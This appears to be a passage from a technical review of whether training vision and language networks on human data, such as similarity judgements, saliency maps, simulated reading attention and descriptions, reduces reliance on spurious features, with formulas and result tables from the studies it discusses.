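Mummadi and colleagues also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal signals. This raised its shape bias or its robustness considerably. The network must already have computed the useful features but given them little weight, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they retrained the last layer on Waterbirds.

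### Cues that would survive the diet

Only the experiment with planted cues measures reliance on a spurious feature. The cue-conflict test measures a preference for shape, and the damaged-image test measures resistance to noise. The hidden-shape test comes closer, because a network that names the forest instead of the guitar resembles one that relies on the grass instead of the cow. But the forest did not predict "guitar" in the training data, so the test doesn't show what happens when a learned correlation no longer holds.

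The developmental diet may not help against the cues that Malhotra and colleagues planted. Blur and the contrast threshold would hide a single pixel early in training, but the pixel would become visible as the simulated eye matured. In their experiments, a VGG-16 that had first learned the classes without the pixel still switched to it completely once it appeared. In Malhotra and colleagues' later work, networks that had learned to prefer shape from repainted images also abandoned that preference for a more predictive feature. The diet's effect did last until the end of training on ordinary photographs, but those photographs contained no planted feature that revealed the class.

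Backgrounds pose a different problem because they remain recognizable even in the blurry images used at the start of training. It takes much more blur to hide the difference between a lake and a forest than to hide a bird's beak and feet. Early training might therefore make the background even more available relative to the bird. However, the drop in scene recall from about 60% to 20% is evidence of the opposite effect. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds would show which effect is larger, but none of the three studies of developmental diets measured it.

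## Training on human judgements, attention and language

The developmental diets imitate the conditions in which people learn to see. Researchers can also train a network on records of what people already know, such as which objects they find similar, which parts of a picture they consider important, or how they describe what they see. Usually this means adding a term to the loss that grows as the network departs from the human data:

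$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{human}}$$

λ sets the weight of the human data. When a shortcut and the intended rule fit the labels equally well, the second term can break the tie only if the two rules fit the human data differently.

### Odd-one-out judgements

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started from 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. Each person saw pictures of three objects and chose the one least like the other two. The pictures covered only 1,854 objects, too few to retrain a large network, so the researchers used the judgements to adjust a network that could then produce more of them.

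This "teacher" was SigLIP, which turns a picture into a list of 1,152 numbers. The similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of matching entries in their lists. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted one matrix and one offset to transform the lists so that the most similar pair in a triplet is usually the pair people left together. The transformation raised the share of triplets on which the teacher matched people's choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would match 33.3%, and because people disagree with each other, no model could do much better than 66.7%.

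The teacher then supplied answers for ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs. Each triplet had two photographs from one cluster of similar images and one from another. "Student" networks learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures *i* and *j*, the probability that they are the closest pair, and the loss on one triplet, are

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau}+e^{s_{13}/\tau}+e^{s_{23}/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{human}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p^{\text{teacher}} \log\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}}{p^{\text{student}}}$$

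where τ controls how sharply the probabilities differ. A further penalty keeps the student's parameters close to their starting values.

In an invented example, three images show a dog on a street, a cat on a sofa and a truck on a street. With τ = 1 and a similarity of 2 for dog and cat and 0 for the other pairs, the teacher gives a probability of 0.79 to dog and cat and 0.11 to each of the other pairs. A student that relies partly on the street might give 0.4 to dog and cat, 0.4 to dog and truck, and 0.2 to cat and truck. Its loss is 0.32, which it can lower by giving the street less weight. Something similar seems to have happened with lizards in one network. It originally placed them near plants and fruit that shared their texture, colour or background, and after training it placed them near other animals.

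To test how well networks agree with people, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 participants. The table shows how often networks chose the same picture as the majority of participants when the three objects came from very different categories. ViT-B is a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The middle column is a control, in which student networks copied the teacher before it was fitted to human judgements.

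| Student | Original | After copying the unadjusted teacher | After copying the adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. The human data mattered, especially for DINOv2, whose agreement with human judgements fell when it was trained to copy the unadjusted teacher.

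The human data mattered less for practical performance. When a classifier had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, the adjusted students beat the original networks in 32 of 40 comparisons, but most of this gain also appeared when the teacher was unadjusted. The human judgements added a small but statistically significant improvement, giving better results in 80 of 110 comparisons.

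Muttenthaler and colleagues tested distribution shift with BREEDS, a set of benchmarks in which a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every student improved on all four versions. These gains are out of distribution, but the task is close to the training, which moves images from the same broad category closer together. A network with no other pretraining did about as well as the pretrained ones on two of the four versions. BREEDS also changes the breed of dog but doesn't deliberately break a correlation between the dog and its surroundings.

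Results on other shifts varied. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, but by only 1.8 points on damaged images and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The SigLIP students got slightly worse on damaged images and renditions.

### Marking the important parts

Odd-one-out choices don't show which part of a picture a person used. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a photograph they think matter for recognising the object. A partner sees the marked parts on a blank canvas and tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The game produced maps of the marked parts for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Players mostly marked animals'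 faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, and marked very little background.

The network's equivalent is a saliency map, which records how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Fel and colleagues' method, harmonisation, penalises the difference between the two maps:

$$L_{\text{human}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z\big(P_i(g)\big)^{+} - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+} \right\|_2$$

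Here *g* is the network's map and φ the human one. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the *i*-th of *N* scales, so the maps have to agree in outline as well as in detail. The function *z* subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which makes the values in the two maps comparable. The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. Photographs without a human map contribute only to the ordinary loss.

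Fel and colleagues score agreement as the correlation between the maps, divided by how well people's maps agree with each other. Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy by about 4%. The best of 84 networks without this training scored 38%. Part of any such score may reflect only people's tendency to mark the middle of a picture. The average of all the human maps, which does not depend on what is in the photograph, scored at least as high as half of the 84 networks.

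The accuracy gain is in-distribution, and harmonisation trains the saliency maps directly, so neither result shows that the network relies less on spurious features. Because two observers can agree on which regions matter and still use them differently, Fel and colleagues ran a separate experiment, which provides more independent evidence. They revealed only a share of the important pixels in 200 photographs and gave people 550 milliseconds to decide whether each showed an animal. As more pixels became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary one's, although the loss did not require this.

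### The right region and the wrong feature

ClickMe's maps record which parts of an image people believe they use to recognise an object. A person may recognise a blurry cow partly by the pasture and still mark only the cow. The partner has to recognise the object from the marked parts, so the game checks that those parts are sufficient, but it doesn't check that people ignore the rest. The partner is a neural network (VGG-16), so players may also learn to mark whatever helps it. An older version of the game paired two people, but it covers only 200 photographs.

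Eye tracking avoids some of these problems. *GazeRIB* (2026) uses recordings of where radiologists looked on 80 chest X-rays. It blacks out the regions they didn't look at and trains a network on what remains. It then retrains the final layer on complete X-rays, which are the kind of image the classifier will be given in a clinic. If a metal marker predicts the disease in those images, the final layer can learn to use any trace of the marker that the earlier layers pass on.

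Later training can undo such a remedy even more thoroughly if it changes the whole network. Zaazou and Thomas trained an image encoder to ignore backgrounds. The encoder did well on Waterbirds while frozen, but worst-group accuracy fell sharply once they fine-tuned it on the skewed training set. They recommend leaving the encoder frozen. Their method didn't use human judgements, but a preference learned from people might be just as fragile.

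Attention guidance also works only if the spurious feature lies outside the object being classified. The two datasets in *Learning to Look* (2025), which guides attention with a vision-language model, show why. In DecoyMNIST, small patches appear alongside each digit, so a map that covers only the digit would exclude them. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the colours are reversed in the test. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a network could attend only to the digit and still classify it by colour.

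When every training bird appears against its usual background, perfect attention to the bird could raise worst-group accuracy by around 50 percentage points. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results for a network that sees only the bird in both training and testing, as if its attention were perfect. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on a version with no exceptions to the usual backgrounds in training. Ordinary training without exceptions scored 33% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, though the set-ups may differ.

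### Simulated readers

In *HuaSLIM*, the most direct test of attention guidance against known shortcuts, Ren and Xiong (2023) guided the language models BERT and RoBERTa with estimates of how long a reader would look at each word. The estimates come from E-Z Reader, a computer model of eye movements, although Ren and Xiong call them human attention.

They first looked for words with a suspicious link to a label. Transformers use attention weights to determine how much each word contributes to the result. Ren and Xiong score the link between word *t* and label *y* as

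$$p(t,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid t)}{p(y)}$$

where the probabilities come from adding up attention weights instead of counting words. They calculate this once with the network's attention and once with the simulated reader's, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1. A word's shortcut degree is the difference between the two scores divided by the network's score. If a word scores 0.8 with the network's attention and 0.2 with the reader's, its shortcut degree is 0.75.

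Training then discourages confidence on examples that contain such words. A first copy of the network provides target probabilities for a second, and these are spread more evenly across the labels when an example has a high total shortcut degree. If the first copy's raw scores for three labels are 4, 0 and 0, the top label gets a target of 96% at a temperature of 1. Adding a shortcut degree of 1 raises the temperature to 2, which halves the scores and lowers the target to 79%. A separate loss term pulls the second copy's attention towards the simulated reader's.

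The table gives BERT's accuracy on the inference dataset MNLI and on three tests in which familiar word cues mislead. HANS has sentence pairs with shared words. Symmetric is a fact-checking test in which cue words such as "not" no longer indicate the answer. The last column has question pairs from PAWS that share most of their words but differ in meaning.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric | PAWS, different meanings |
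|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 23.2% |
| Full method | 84.7% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 52.7% |
| Without the attention loss | 84.3% | 68.9% | 61.2% | 46.4% |
| Without comparing the two attention scores | 84.2% | 66.3% | 58.8% | 39.7% |
| Without adjusting the softness of targets | 84.6% | 64.2% | 56.8% | 35.0% |

Reliance on these cues fell without any loss of in-distribution accuracy. RoBERTa's score on HANS also rose, from 68.3% to 75.5%. But the gains are partial. On PAWS, BERT ended up barely better than chance on pairs with different meanings, while it got 91% of the pairs with the same meaning right. HANS scores also vary between studies, and ordinary BERT scored only about 52% in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests.

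Training the network's attention to be more like a reader's contributed little on HANS, where removing the loss term for it lowered the score by only 1.2 points. Adjusting the softness of the targets mattered most. That adjustment resembles giving less weight to examples that are easy for a biased network, a method that needs no human data. The simulated reader helped to identify the suspicious words, a step that added 3.8 points on HANS and 13 on PAWS.

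It is uncertain how human-like this help was. E-Z Reader's estimates depend largely on how long, common and predictable a word is, not on the reader's task. A short, common word like "not" would therefore probably get little attention even when the answer depends on it. That may have helped in these tests, because the negation words were misleading cues.

### Descriptions and programs

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can learn human preferences from the way people describe things. They used 4 × 4 boards of red and white tiles. To find patterns that people consider natural, they showed participants a board with one tile hidden and asked them to guess its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. They then hid a different tile on the completed board and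 showed it to the next participant. After many rounds, lines, letters and other regular shapes became common.

They also needed boards with statistics similar to those of the human boards but without the human preference for simple rules. They trained a small network to predict each tile of the human boards from the other 15, which it did with over 99% accuracy, and then used its predictions to generate new boards. The two sets had similar numbers of red tiles.

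Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to uncover all the red tiles on a covered board, starting with one red tile showing, while uncovering as few white tiles as possible. The agent trained only on boards made by people, but it did better on new machine-made boards than on new human-made ones. People showed the opposite pattern, so the agent had evidently learned something other than the rules people see.

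They then had the agent also predict a numerical summary of the hidden board while it played. In one version, a language model produced the summary by converting people's descriptions of the board into 768 numbers. There were 500 boards, with 9 to 12 descriptions each. In another version, the summary came from programs that draw the board by moving a pen. DreamCoder, the system that wrote the programs, can save a useful sequence of steps, such as the one that draws a U, and reuse it as a single command. Three control conditions used the same boards without such abstractions.

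| What the agent also predicts | Boards on which it does better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| The board itself, tile by tile | No significant difference |
| Artificial descriptions listing the row and column of each red tile | Machine-made |
| People's descriptions | Human |
| Programs without reusable commands | No significant difference |
| Programs with reusable commands | Human |

The artificial descriptions contain everything needed to reproduce the board, so the extra information alone can't explain the result. Language isn't essential, since programs with reusable commands had the same effect. Both successful versions use abstraction. People write "a U shape" instead of listing seven tiles, and DreamCoder saves a command for the same shape. Boards with short human descriptions also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save commands.

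Kumar and colleagues' results are good evidence that a network can acquire a human inductive bias from descriptions, at least on tiny boards, but they aren't evidence of less shortcut learning. The agent trained on people's descriptions did better than the original agent on human boards but worse on machine-made ones. Kumar and colleagues count both changes as success because people show the same pattern. By the usual standard, though, doing worse on the machine-made boards is a loss of out-of-distribution accuracy. Testing for a shortcut would have required boards that follow the human rules but have different tile-by-tile statistics.

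Collecting descriptions becomes expensive in larger settings. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) avoids this by having a language model, instead of people, write candidate concepts, then fitting the probability of each concept to people's judgements.

### Language guidance on Waterbirds

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested language guidance on benchmarks with known spurious features. They used pretrained language models instead of collecting new human data, so any human knowledge came indirectly, through text. Their explicit guidance adds a loss that makes the similarities between images resemble the similarities between written descriptions of their classes. Their implicit guidance inserts a frozen part of a language model between the image network and its final layer.

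| Test group | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Women who aren't blonde (CelebA) | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Blonde men (CelebA) | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with a tint for each class | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |

The gains on the celebrity portraits are substantial, but the networks still misclassified four out of five waterbirds on land. These networks started from an unusually low level, since even ordinarily trained networks reached 60% or more on the worst group in the main Waterbirds studies. Both kinds of guidance also made the networks rely more on shape and less on texture in cue-conflict images, so a network can become more human-like on that measure while its worst-group accuracy stays near 20%.

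The formula for explicit guidance helps to explain the weak result. If $\bar F_v$ holds the image features and $\bar F_l$ the description features for a batch of *N* images, with each row scaled to length 1, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\left\| \bar F_v \bar F_v^{\top} - \bar F_l \bar F_l^{\top} \right\|^2$$

Every image in a class has the same description, so the language side of the formula is 1 for two images of the same class and a fixed value for two images of different classes. With only two classes, the language model contributes a single number, the similarity between the descriptions of a landbird and a waterbird. That number contains no information about beaks or feet, and a network that relies on the background can match it on every image where the background fits the type of bird.

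Richer descriptions might help, but they could also introduce the spurious association. People mention water when they write about waterbirds, so a language model is likely to link the two. Similarity judgements carry a related risk, because participants can group objects by colour or other superficial features. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is flawed and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

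### Accurate networks and primate vision

Neural networks used to become more human-like as they became more accurate. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that this trend has stalled or reversed on three measures. One is how well a network predicts the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. At that peak, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural activity.

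The second measure uses recordings made while monkeys looked at different parts of a picture, and the third uses the ClickMe maps. Both show the same rise and fall. Of several hundred networks, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. EVA-02, one of those four, dates from 2023 but matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, design nor training data explained which ones matched the neurons better. Harmonisation did improve the match, so the decline isn't inevitable.

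Linsley and colleagues suggest that accurate networks exploit features that people don't use, such as background textures. In the saliency maps they show, an ordinary transformer relies on watermarks and scenery. If they are right, the decline is a sign of growing shortcut learning. But a network may also differ from people because it has found a core feature that people can't use, like the single informative patch that Malhotra and colleagues' participants never learned. Fel and colleagues had left both explanations open.

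Linsley and colleagues cite earlier work in which more accurate networks made errors more like people's, so a network's behaviour can become more human-like while its saliency maps become less so. They also found similar reversals, with more accurate networks resembling primates less, when they measured accuracy on harder versions of ImageNet. If the divergence came mainly from shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar images, the networks that do best on these harder tests should resemble primates more.
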